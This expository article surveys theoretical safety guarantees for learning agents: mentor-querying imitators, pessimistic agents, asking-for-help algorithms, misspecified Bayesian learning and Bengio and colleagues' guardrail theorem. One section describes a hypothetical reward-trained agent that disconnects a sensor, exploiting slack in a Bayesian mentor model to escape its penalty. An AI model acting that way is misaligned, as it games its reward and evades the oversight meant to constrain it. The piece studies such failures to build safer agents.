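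At each step the imitator forms the plausible set of models, using the same α rule as for theories about the world. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns it. If the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the mentor to pick the action.

Suppose two models are plausible and the mentor can either wait or open a valve:

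| | Model A | Model B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Open the valve | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ask the mentor | | | 0.3 |

If model A is true, the valve opens with probability 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13, compared with 0.1 if the mentor made every decision. If model B is true, the probability is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.22, below the mentor's 0.4. If the probability of opening the valve were zero under model A, the imitator would never open it without asking the mentor.

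Now let A be true, give both models a prior weight of 0.5 and set α = 0.01. Each answer from the mentor provides about 0.23 nats of evidence for A on average, and B leaves the set once the odds against it pass 99 to 1. At the average rate this takes about 20 answers, or 68 steps. The imitator then acts exactly as the mentor would and never asks again.

If unlucky answers remove A from the set instead, the mistake is permanent, because the imitator stops asking and gets no further evidence. As with theories about the world, Theorem 2 implies that the probability of the true model ever leaving the set is at most α/p (2 per cent here), where p is the model's prior weight.

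### How rare do the questions become?

Let θ be the probability that the imitator asks at a given step, and A the number of available actions. Theorem 1 states that

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ s, where s = A × (24/p + 12) / α³.

The sum can be finite only if θ tends to zero, so questions become rare, but they need not stop. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum of its cubes would be finite, but the imitator would still ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million.

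The cubes arise because the imitator sees the mentor act only with probability θ, which is itself the measure of disagreement among the plausible models. If it saw the mentor act at every step, a similar theorem would bound the sum of the squared disagreement, without the extra factor of θ.

By Theorem 3, the imitator's own choices converge to the mentor's. As long as the true model is in the plausible set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does, and the shortfalls sum to θ over all actions. In the example with A true, the shortfall is 0.3 for waiting and zero for opening the valve. The sum of the cubed gaps therefore has the same bound as in Theorem 1, divided by 1 − α/p because the theorem excludes runs in which the true model drops out of the set.

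The bound s is very loose. In the two-model example it is 120 million, but θ is 0.3 for about 68 steps, so its cubes add up to only about 1.8. Since α must be smaller than p, the bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/p, and halving both α and p multiplies it by almost 16. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and do not know whether a better rate is possible.

One suggestion is to let a mentor make the first N decisions and use the resulting posterior as the new prior. If, at each step, half of the remaining weight is on models that confidently predict the wrong action, the true model's weight nearly doubles each time, and 20 decisions can raise it from one in a million to nearly 1. But this helps little if each false model differs from the true one at only one step, and that step is different for each model, because the mentor's decisions then eliminate the false models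 one at a time.

### A travel agency with half a million models

In a toy experiment, Cohen and colleagues had the imitator recommend restaurants to three clients of a travel agency. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the mentor says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the mentor. A client quits if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as probable under some other set of preferences as under the client's own.

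Some clients want a certain feature every time and quit after a single recommendation without it. As long as any plausible model gives that feature a probability of 1, the lowest probability across the plausible models for a restaurant without it is zero, so the imitator can't recommend such a restaurant on its own.

The imitator used α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs with different random seeds, it queried the mentor an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. That is about 1.5 per cent of all steps. Clients want a recommendation in only three steps out of eight, so the mentor handled about 4 per cent of requests. If the models start with equal weights, the bound s for this problem is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

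The small α made the imitator cautious for a long time. After 1,000 steps of one run, the plausible models still assigned probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44 to a certain combination of features for the second client. The best-supported model assigned it 0.22, but the imitator chose that combination unaided with a probability of only 0.11.

The experiment shows that an agent can ask far fewer questions than the theorem's upper bound, at least when the same three situations keep recurring and the true model is among the candidates. A mentor who faced a new kind of client every day would have to answer many more questions.

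### Do unlikely events stay unlikely?

An imitator that chooses nearly the right actions might still cause an accident that the mentor would have avoided. Theorem 5 addresses this risk, assuming the environment and the mentor are "fair", meaning they respond to an action the same way whoever chose it. A client who quits on learning that a program made the recommendation would violate this assumption.

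As long as the true model is in the plausible set, the probability that the imitator and the mentor together take any action is at most 1 + θ times the probability that the mentor alone would take it. In the valve example with A true, this limit is 1.3 × 0.1 = 0.13. Over a whole run these factors multiply, and their product is at most e raised to the sum of the θs. If that sum never exceeded 20, an accident with a one-in-a-trillion chance under the mentor alone would have at most about a one-in-2,000 chance under the two together.

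The proof can't assume such a limit, because Theorem 1 only bounds an average. The accident might happen in exactly those rare runs in which the imitator keeps asking for unusually long. Let m be the probability of a bad event within t steps if the mentor makes every decision, and q the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the set. The proof shows that

m ≥ q × exp(−(t² × s / q)^(1/3)),

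and Theorem 5 turns this into an upper limit on q. As m tends to zero the limit does too, but extremely slowly. For the two-model example over 100 steps, it falls below 1 only if m is below roughly 10⁻⁴⁶⁰⁰.

The theorem therefore has little numerical value for events merely improbable under the mentor. It is much stronger for events the mentor would never cause. If m is zero, so is q, and the only remaining risk is that the true model leaves the set.

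### A pessimist that can outdo its mentor

An imitator can't do better than the mentor it copies. Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that pursues reward and uses a mentor to make up for how little it explores on its own. The agent collects theories of the world in order of posterior weight, highest first, until their total weight exceeds β, say 0.95. It judges each policy by the lowest expected reward that any of these theories gives it, and looks for the policy where this worst-case reward is highest. Cohen and Hutter call the agent pessimistic and this highest worst-case reward the pessimistic value.

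To decide whether to defer to its mentor, the agent samples a theory of the world and a model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds the pessimistic value plus a random positive amount. For instance, if the mentor would earn 0.7, the pessimistic value is 0.4 and the random amount is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 0.15. It also defers whenever the pessimistic value is zero. If a theory predicted disaster whatever the agent did, this agent would hand the decision to the mentor, while a guardrail would reject every action.

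The main safety result is that, for any event in a broad class, the agent will probably never cause it unless the mentor has already done so. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or even know how to define it.

The proof uses a twin of the true world that behaves identically until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. The dogmatic prior used similar twins to trap AIXI, but here they keep the agent safe. Until the event happens, the twin fits the data as well as the true theory, so its weight, like the true theory's, is unlikely to fall far. If β is close enough to 1, the twin stays among the theories the agent considers, and any policy that immediately causes the event has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent therefore prefers any policy with a positive pessimistic value, and if there is none, it defers.

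The probability of failure is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the twin's prior weight. If w is 0.001, a 95 per cent guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99995. The twin must also be on the agent's list of theories. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every theory that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory, so the result covers events that a program can detect within similar limits.

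The theorem applies to both good and bad novelties. A sufficiently pessimistic agent won't be the first to open even a useful valve, so the mentor has to go first. Once the mentor has opened a valve safely, "opening a valve" is no longer unprecedented. "Opening a valve at high pressure" may still be unprecedented, but that event has its own twin, probably with a lower prior weight, and its own probability of failure.

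With probability 1, the value of a pessimistic agent's policy eventually reaches or exceeds that of the mentor's policy, to within any margin, and the probability of deferring tends to zero. The theorem gives no rate at which the agent catches up. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and another with reward 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

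### Why staying close to a predicted mentor is not enough

Another way to combine reward with a trusted policy is to train an agent for reward and penalise it for departing from a model that predicts what a trusted party would do. Developers commonly train language models this way, measuring the departure by relative entropy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this penalty is unreliable for an advanced agent if the predictor is Bayesian. According to a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, this is because a Bayesian predictor in uncertain settings still allows actions that the trusted party would be unlikely to take, and the agent can exploit this.

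Suppose an agent could earn a high reward forever by disconnecting a sensor, in a situation the mentor has never faced. The mentor would never disconnect it, but one model, with a weight of 0.01, predicts that the mentor certainly would, and all other models give this a probability of zero. The Bayesian average therefore gives disconnection a probability of 0.01. The agent incurs a one-time penalty of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, for disconnecting the sensor, and a large enough reward outweighs it. The penalty would be infinite if it were measured against the mentor's real policy.

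In this case, the lowest probability among the plausible models is zero, so an agent held to that minimum would have to leave the decision to the mentor. The 2024 paper proposes this kind of rule under the name "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Its main argument is theoretical, and it describes the systems of the time as too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. In experiments, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model for reward and found evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice.

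### Asking for help without a posterior

These Bayesian agents need a posterior over complete models, which usually takes too much computation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use the distance between situations instead. They assume that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the probability of catastrophe differs from the probability under the mentor's own choice by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. They call this local generalization.

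The following example proves that this assumption alone is not enough. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, L is 1 and there are two actions. We divide the interval into 10,000 sections, and knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent predict which is safe in the others. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and causes a catastrophe with probability 1/20,000 in the middle.

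An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, each with an average 1/40,000 risk of catastrophe. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor faces no risk. For any algorithm whose rate of asking tends to zero, there are cases in which catastrophe becomes almost certain as the number of steps grows, even though the mentor would always avoid it.

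Plaut and colleagues then show that the agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless. Their algorithm predicts the mentor's action with a standard method, then asks for help if it has no record of the mentor taking that action in a nearby situation. The prediction method makes mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. As the run gets longer, the rate of asking and the *total* extra probability of catastrophe compared with the mentor both tend to zero.

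Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to reward in a sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so if the agent ruins its prospects on the first day, the comparison includes the reward it loses on every later day. They note that Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantee measures the agent's performance only from the position it has already reached. Plaut and colleagues know of two earlier papers on agents with outside help that do include the losses from past mistakes, but both assume finitely many situations.

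They prove that the same algorithm makes both the average loss per step and the rate of asking tend to zero. If the total extra probability of ending up in worse situations is at most r, the agent loses at most about r per step, and r tends to zero as the run gets longer.

The rates depend heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The bound on the number of questions in T steps grows like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps for one dimension and about 534,000 for ten. With ten dimensions, the run would have to last 10³³ steps for the bound to fall to the one-dimensional rate of about 3 questions per 100 steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also has to measure distances between situations perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector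 of unfamiliar inputs.

### What the mentor has to provide

All these safety guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent that does nearly as well has a similar chance. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

But the mentor doesn't always have to be good at earning reward. According to Plaut and colleagues, Vanessa Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Her result assumes finitely many situations and hypotheses.

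The mentor also has to remain available. The agent's questions become rare, but the theorems don't give a time after which they stop, and late questions may concern the least familiar situations. The mentor also has to answer quickly when waiting is itself dangerous. A backup driver who is needed only once a month, for example, still has to be ready to take over within seconds.

Finally, the guarantees hold only if the agent's list of models includes the right ones. The imitator needs a correct model of the mentor but no model of the world, since it never predicts the consequences of its actions. The pessimistic agent needs correct models of both the mentor and the world. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues need no prior weights, but the mentor's policy must belong to the known class. A person's behaviour is unlikely to match any program exactly, and Cohen and colleagues concede that in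 many settings it is infeasible to have a list that includes a correct model of the mentor.

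## What happens if the true theory is not among those considered?

If the true theory isn't among those the learner considers, the posterior can shift between false theories forever. It can also concentrate on a theory that predicts almost everything well but is badly wrong about a rare accident. In both cases the bounds on harm can fail, however much data the learner has.

### Two coins that are both wrong

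In Remark B.1 of Bengio and colleagues, a learner observes tosses of a fair coin but considers only two theories, which give heads probabilities p and 1 − p and have prior weights of 1/2 each. If p is 0.7, each head multiplies the odds of the 0.7 theory by 7/3 and each tail divides them by 7/3, so the log odds equal 0.847 × (number of heads − number of tails). Because the coin is fair, the log odds follow a random walk without drift.

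Such a walk crosses every level infinitely often, so the learner alternates forever between being almost certain that the coin favours heads and being almost certain that it favours tails. One of the two false theories has more than 99 per cent of the weight whenever the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least 6, which is the case in 62 per cent of runs after 100 tosses and in 96 per cent after 10,000. Over the first 10,000 tosses, the theory with more weight changes about 40 times on average.

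If one of the two theories were true, the odds of the other theory relative to it would be a supermartingale and would have to converge. Here, each toss multiplies the odds by (7/3 + 3/7)/2, or about 1.38, on average, whichever theory is in the numerator, so the odds are not a supermartingale.

The harm bound based on the plausible set (Proposition 4.5) also fails. Suppose tails causes harm, so the true harm probability is 0.5, and let α = 0.005. If either theory were true, it would have at most a 1 per cent chance of ever leaving the plausible set. But after 100 tosses of the fair coin, the set contains only the 0.7 theory in about 24 per cent of runs, and the bound is then 0.3. In the long run, the bound is too low about half the time.

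### Settling on the closest theory

The fair coin is a special case because it is equally far from both theories. If the true heads probability were 0.51, the log odds would drift towards the 0.7 theory by about 0.017 nats per toss. The total drift would match the standard deviation of the log odds only after about 2,500 tosses, so it would be hard to see at first, but the learner would eventually become certain of the 0.7 theory.

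In general, the log odds between two false theories change on average by the difference between their relative entropies from the truth, so the odds come to favor the closer theory. According to Shalizi, Robert Berk established this for i.i.d. data, under rather strong restrictions on the theories. The posterior concentrates on the theories supported by the prior with the smallest relative entropy from the truth.

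Bengio and colleagues mention that their i.i.d. result can be adapted to this case by replacing the true theory with the set of theories closest to it, whose total weight tends to 1. But in Remark B.1 both theories are in that set, so its weight is 1 from the start and the learner still never settles on one of them. The harm bound then guarantees only an estimate at least as high as that of whichever closest theory has the most weight, and that theory's estimate can be below the true harm probability.

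Shalizi extended the result to dependent data and to infinite families in which every theory is false. The main conditions are:

- each theory has a divergence rate (its long-run relative entropy from the truth per observation), and its log likelihood ratio against the truth, per observation, converges to minus that rate;
- the prior does not put all its weight on theories with an infinite divergence rate;
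- the prior gives exponentially little weight to theories whose likelihoods take long to reach their long-run behaviour, and the other theories reach it together and soon enough.

Under these conditions, the posterior weight of any set of theories tends to zero if the lowest divergence rate in the set is above the lowest rate overall. Shalizi concedes that the timing part of the third condition is awkward to check.

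The third condition excludes theories that just memorise the data. Suppose that for every possible run of tosses, the learner has a theory that the run will repeat for ever. Whatever the first 200 tosses are, one of these theories gave them a probability of 1. That theory will probably fail within a few tosses, but another will then fit the longer run. Let the theories for runs of 200 tosses share a prior weight of 0.00001 equally, and let the 0.7 coin have a prior weight of 0.5. If the true coin is fair and half of the 200 tosses are heads, the posterior odds are about 750 to 1 in favour of the memorising theory over the 0.7 coin. If the fair coin were on the list with a prior weight similar to the 0.7 coin's, it would have a much higher posterior weight than either. Without it, the best remaining coin theory loses an average of 0.087 nats per toss compared with the truth, so the memorising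 theories eventually gain more posterior weight than it has, unless their combined prior weight shrinks faster than that as the runs get longer.

When Shalizi's conditions hold, the learner's forecasts are eventually about as good as those of the closest theories. The squared Hellinger distance between the learner's forecast of the next observation and the true one is, in the limit, at most the lowest divergence rate. This rate can be zero even though every theory is false. In Shalizi's example, the data come from the even process and the learner considers Markov chains of every finite order, none of which is correct. Chains up to any fixed order stay at least some fixed distance from the truth, but chains of higher order come arbitrarily close to it. The posterior therefore keeps moving to chains of higher order, and the forecasts converge to the true ones.

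A cruder guarantee needs none of these conditions. The learner's mixture gives every run of data at least w(R) times the probability that theory R gives it, so

expected total relative entropy of the learner ≤ ln [1 / w(R)] + expected total relative entropy of R.

This holds for every theory R on the list, whether or not the list also contains the true theory. If R loses 0.001 nats per observation, the learner's long-run average loss is at most slightly more than that. A list that contains a nearly correct theory therefore gives nearly as low an average prediction error as one that contains the true theory.

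### The closest theory can be wrong about a rare harm

A low average error says little about rare events. Suppose that each use of a machine produces a reading, high or low, and independently an accident with probability 0.001. The learner considers two theories and gives them equal prior weight:

| | Truth | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a high reading | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
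| Probability of an accident | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Relative entropy from the truth, per use | | 0.0073 nats | 0.0036 nats |

Theory A is right about accidents but slightly wrong about the readings, while theory B is right about the readings but gives accidents a probability 100 times too low. B is still closer to the truth in relative entropy, which weights each error by how often it matters. Each accident multiplies the odds of A over B by 100, but accidents are rare, and every ordinary reading counts against A.

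After 100,000 uses there have been about 100 accidents, and theory B predicted one. The log odds still favour B by 364 nats on average, with a standard deviation of about 60. The plausible set now contains only B for any reasonable α, so the bound on the probability of an accident is 0.00001. More data of the same kind will make the learner even more certain of B.

The problem is worse for rarer harms. A theory that underestimates the probability of a one-in-a-million accident by a factor of 1,000 loses only about 0.000006 nats per use on average. A rival that is right about the accident loses more than that if it gives a high reading a probability of 0.502 instead of 0.5. The rival therefore has to be almost perfect about everything else to keep its posterior weight.

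### When the closest theory depends on the agent's actions

When the learner is an agent that takes actions, two false theories may be accurate about different actions. Which theory is closer to the truth then depends on how often the agent takes each action, and the agent chooses its actions according to the theory it believes.

Suppose an agent has to open one of two valves every day:

| | Truth | Theory A | Theory B |
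|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that valve 1 leaks | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Probability that valve 2 leaks | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The agent opens the valve that it considers safer. While theory A has more weight, it opens valve 1, which A is wrong about. A day without a leak raises the odds of A by 10 per cent and a leak divides them by 10, so the log odds of A fall by 0.14 nats per day on average. Once theory B has more weight, the agent opens valve 2, and the log odds of B fall at the same rate. The agent therefore keeps switching, and in the long run it opens each valve on half of the days.

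The theory the agent prefers always has at least half the weight, so the estimated leak probability of the valve it opens is never above 0.055, although the true probability is 0.1. A guardrail that used the posterior average with a threshold of 0.06 would approve the choice every day. If the true theory were on the list, the agent's forecasts for the actions it takes would converge to the truth, but here they never do. Using the highest estimate in the plausible set gives a bound of 0.1 as long as both theories are in the set, because one of them is right about each valve.

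Economists have studied such behaviour for decades. Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that a monopolist with a false model of demand can cycle between actions for ever. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo then gave a general description of where such agents can end up, in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), which appeared in a journal in 2016. A Berk–Nash equilibrium consists of long-run frequencies for the actions and a set of beliefs that fit together in two ways:

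- the agent takes only actions that are optimal given its beliefs;
- its beliefs give weight only to the theories with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, averaged over the actions at those frequencies.

In the valve example, the only equilibrium is to open each valve half the time and believe each theory with probability 1/2. If the agent always opened valve 1, theory B would be closer to the truth, and an agent that believed B would switch to valve 2. *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (2024) proves that, with two actions and under its assumptions about the theories, the action frequencies of a myopic Bayesian agent converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium with probability 1. Only the frequencies have to converge, and in the valve example the agent's beliefs keep moving around even odds.

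*Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) applies the concept to decisions whose effects carry over from one period to the next. It says that when the list includes the true theory, beliefs concentrate on the truth and actions are optimal. This requires that the agent's actions produce data that can distinguish the theories. The seller stuck at an uninformative price also meets both conditions for an equilibrium, because both demand models are exactly right at that price.

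### Exploration may not help

With a correct list, an agent in a bandit problem learns the truth if it keeps trying every action. With a false list, it can try every action infinitely often and still become certain of the wrong theory. Suppose the two valves now differ in safety:

| | Truth | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that valve 1 leaks | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Probability that valve 2 leaks | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

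Valve 2 is five times safer than valve 1. An agent that believes theory A opens valve 1, and A is right about that valve. To be careful, the agent opens valve 2 instead on a random 10 per cent of days. Each opening of valve 1 counts 0.017 nats against theory B, and each opening of valve 2 counts 0.071 nats against theory A. The average over all days is 0.0071 nats per day against A and 0.0150 against B, so A remains closer to the truth.

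After 10,000 days the agent has opened valve 2 about 1,000 times and seen about 10 leaks, where theory A implied 100. It is still practically certain of A, which leads B by 79 nats on average, and it keeps using the more dangerous valve. The evidence would favour B only if the agent opened valve 2 on more than 19 per cent of days. But an agent that starts by believing B opens valve 2 and has no reason to change, so the outcome can depend on the starting beliefs.

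General results proved by Drew Fudenberg, Giacomo Lanzani and Philipp Strack in 2021 show that if the agent's action settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium that meets a somewhat stricter condition. Each of the most robust of these equilibria can be the long-run outcome with probability as close to 1 as we like, given suitable starting beliefs. This is true regardless of which equilibrium is best for the agent or safest for anyone else.

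### Can anyone check that the truth is on the list?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note submitted to the forum LessWrong in 2026, argues that assuming realizability makes the harm bound of Bengio and colleagues circular. To confirm the assumption, one would have to verify that the list contains a theory that correctly describes every detail of the world relevant to harm. For a system with open-ended uses, the note argues, this is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. The note doesn't present this as a refutation and calls the mathematical gap tractable in principle. The forum's automatic filter rejected the note under its rule against text written by language models, but the argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.

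The objection is right that the data can't confirm the assumption. In the machine example, the learner's growing certainty of theory B doesn't show that both theories are false. Someone could notice this by comparing the 100 accidents with the one accident that B implied, but that only works for harms that have already happened many times.

The charge of circularity is overstated. The bound is useful because it requires knowing only that the true theory is among those considered, which is much less than knowing which one it is. A list can also contain the true theory because it is very long, without anyone having checked the theories one by one.

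When realizability fails, an approximate version of the guarantee still holds for a limited time, although the note claims that there is none. Suppose the list contains a theory that gives heads a probability of 0.51 when the coin is fair. If this theory were true, it would leave the plausible set with probability at most δ. By Pinsker's inequality, the real probability that it leaves within n tosses is at most δ + 0.01√n. With δ = 0.05, this bound is 10 per cent after 25 tosses and 15 per cent after 100, and it reaches 100 per cent after about 9,000, when it no longer gives any information. An error of 0.001 instead of 0.01 would make the guarantee last 100 times as long. A small persistent error therefore weakens the guarantee gradually and eventually destroys it. Even while the guarantee holds, it concerns the harm probability under the nearly correct theory, so that theory must also be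 nearly correct about harm.

### A longer list

The most direct reply to the objection is to consider every theory that a computer program can express. Bengio and colleagues do this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, but they still require at least one correct causal model to be among those considered. They justify this requirement by noting that their models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which is enough to express every known scientific model. The prior gives exponentially less weight to longer descriptions.

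This makes realizability much more believable, but it creates a bigger problem for bounding harm than for prediction. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe and its prior weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit on total prediction error is 693 nats, which is tolerable when the learner has plenty of data. For the harm bound to hold with 95 per cent confidence, however, α would have to be below 5 × 10⁻³⁰³, which would make the guardrail far more overcautious.

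The true theory may also be missing when the learner is part of the world it describes. A mixture of all computable theories isn't computable, so a world containing a learner that uses this mixture may not match any of the theories considered. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the world is harder to model when the predictor is part of it. Their design treats each released prediction as an intervention, so the predictor has to account for that prediction's effects when it forecasts the future.

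### Theories that cover less

Another option is to use partial theories. The 2024 paper suggests that these would make the bound easier to compute and could also remove the need for a single model that is right about everything.

In the machine example, the learner could keep separate weights for the two accident probabilities, 0.001 and 0.00001, and update them only on whether an accident happened. The errors about readings would then no longer affect these weights. Starting from even odds, the correct accident probability would gain 0.0036 nats per use on average and reach odds of 99 to 1 after about 1,270 uses.

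The proof that the truth's weight rarely falls far also works for partial theories of this kind. It requires only that one of them give the correct probability of each accident record, given everything observed before. The rest of the world can be arbitrarily complicated, but the correct probability may depend on it, so a theory of accidents that ignores it could still be false. A learner that ignores the readings also loses any information they contain about the danger of actions it has never tried. Bengio and colleagues do not work out how to choose the parts or combine their bounds.

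Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, allows hypotheses to be incomplete. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it is correct if the true distribution is anywhere in the set. The agent judges each policy by its worst expected result over the set.

For example, one hypothesis might be that an accident has a probability of at most 0.002 on every use, with no claim about the readings. This is true in the machine example, and its worst-case harm probability of 0.002 is a valid bound, though twice the real figure. A limit of 0.0005 would be false and would make the bound too low, although 100 accidents in 100,000 uses would eventually count heavily against it. If the agent has no grounds for any claim about an untried action, the hypothesis has to allow every probability, and the worst case is certain harm. The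 agent still needs a true hypothesis on its list, but a limited claim is easier to get right than a complete theory.

### Learning more slowly

Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen proposed a different remedy in 2017, which changes the updating rule. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, so each observation counts for less:

w(T | D) ∝ w(T) × P(D | T)^η.

The method is meant for cases where the ordinary posterior does not concentrate on the closest theory, and it works well against the memorising theories. A memoriser fits the data perfectly, so its likelihood is 1 for any η, but its prior weight halves with every additional toss. Tempering therefore raises only the 0.7 coin's likelihood, and with η below about 0.89 the coin ends up with more posterior weight than the memoriser.

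Tempering does not help with the rare accident. It multiplies the log likelihood ratio between theories A and B by η, so the posterior still comes to favour B, only later. With α = 0.005 and average data, keeping A in the plausible set after 100,000 uses would require η below about 0.015. η would have to keep falling as the data accumulated, and then the learner would hardly learn anything. A fixed η also does not stop the swings in Remark B.1, because a random walk with smaller steps still passes every level.

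### Safety relative to the learner's own beliefs

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues proposes a predictor that approximates the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset and answers questions behind a guardrail. The paper's main safety theorem avoids the problem of a missing true theory by measuring safety in terms of whether training might produce a dangerous predictor.

To define danger, the paper compares two policies: answering every question the guardrail lets through, and never answering. A predictor is dangerous if the first policy raises the log odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. The paper calculates these log odds under the posterior, not under the true distribution. At every step of training,

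probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training might raise such a fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, so the guardrail has to make 10,000 mistakes in the same direction. If the mistakes were independent and each had a probability of 0.01, the probability of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figures are only meant to convey the scale. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens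 after someone uses its answers.

The proof of this theorem does not use realizability, so the objection about checking the list does not apply to it. But the theorem covers less, because R counts only predictors that are dangerous by the posterior's standard, and the posterior itself can be wrong. In the machine example, a perfectly trained predictor would assign an accident the same probability as the posterior, 0.00001. It would count as safe by definition, although accidents are 100 times more common than that. The argument from coordination does not protect against such errors either, because a single false belief about one kind of advice could cause all 10,000 of the chatbot guardrail's mistakes.

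The paper acknowledges that the posterior can be wrong if the list of models or the prior is bad, and that someone could deliberately choose the prior or the data to steer the results. It does not address honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

The guarantee requires a further assumption, which the paper calls guardrail adequacy, even when the predictor matches the posterior exactly. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, and small risks can add up, as they did over 25 steps in the bandit experiment. The paper assumes that the total risk stays within the limit when the posterior is the predictor, and leaves the designers of a particular system to show that it does. It does not settle whether the guarantee holds when several such predictors interact.

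C and R cannot currently be computed. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss. The search would refute the claim that R is small if it found many, but it could not prove the claim.
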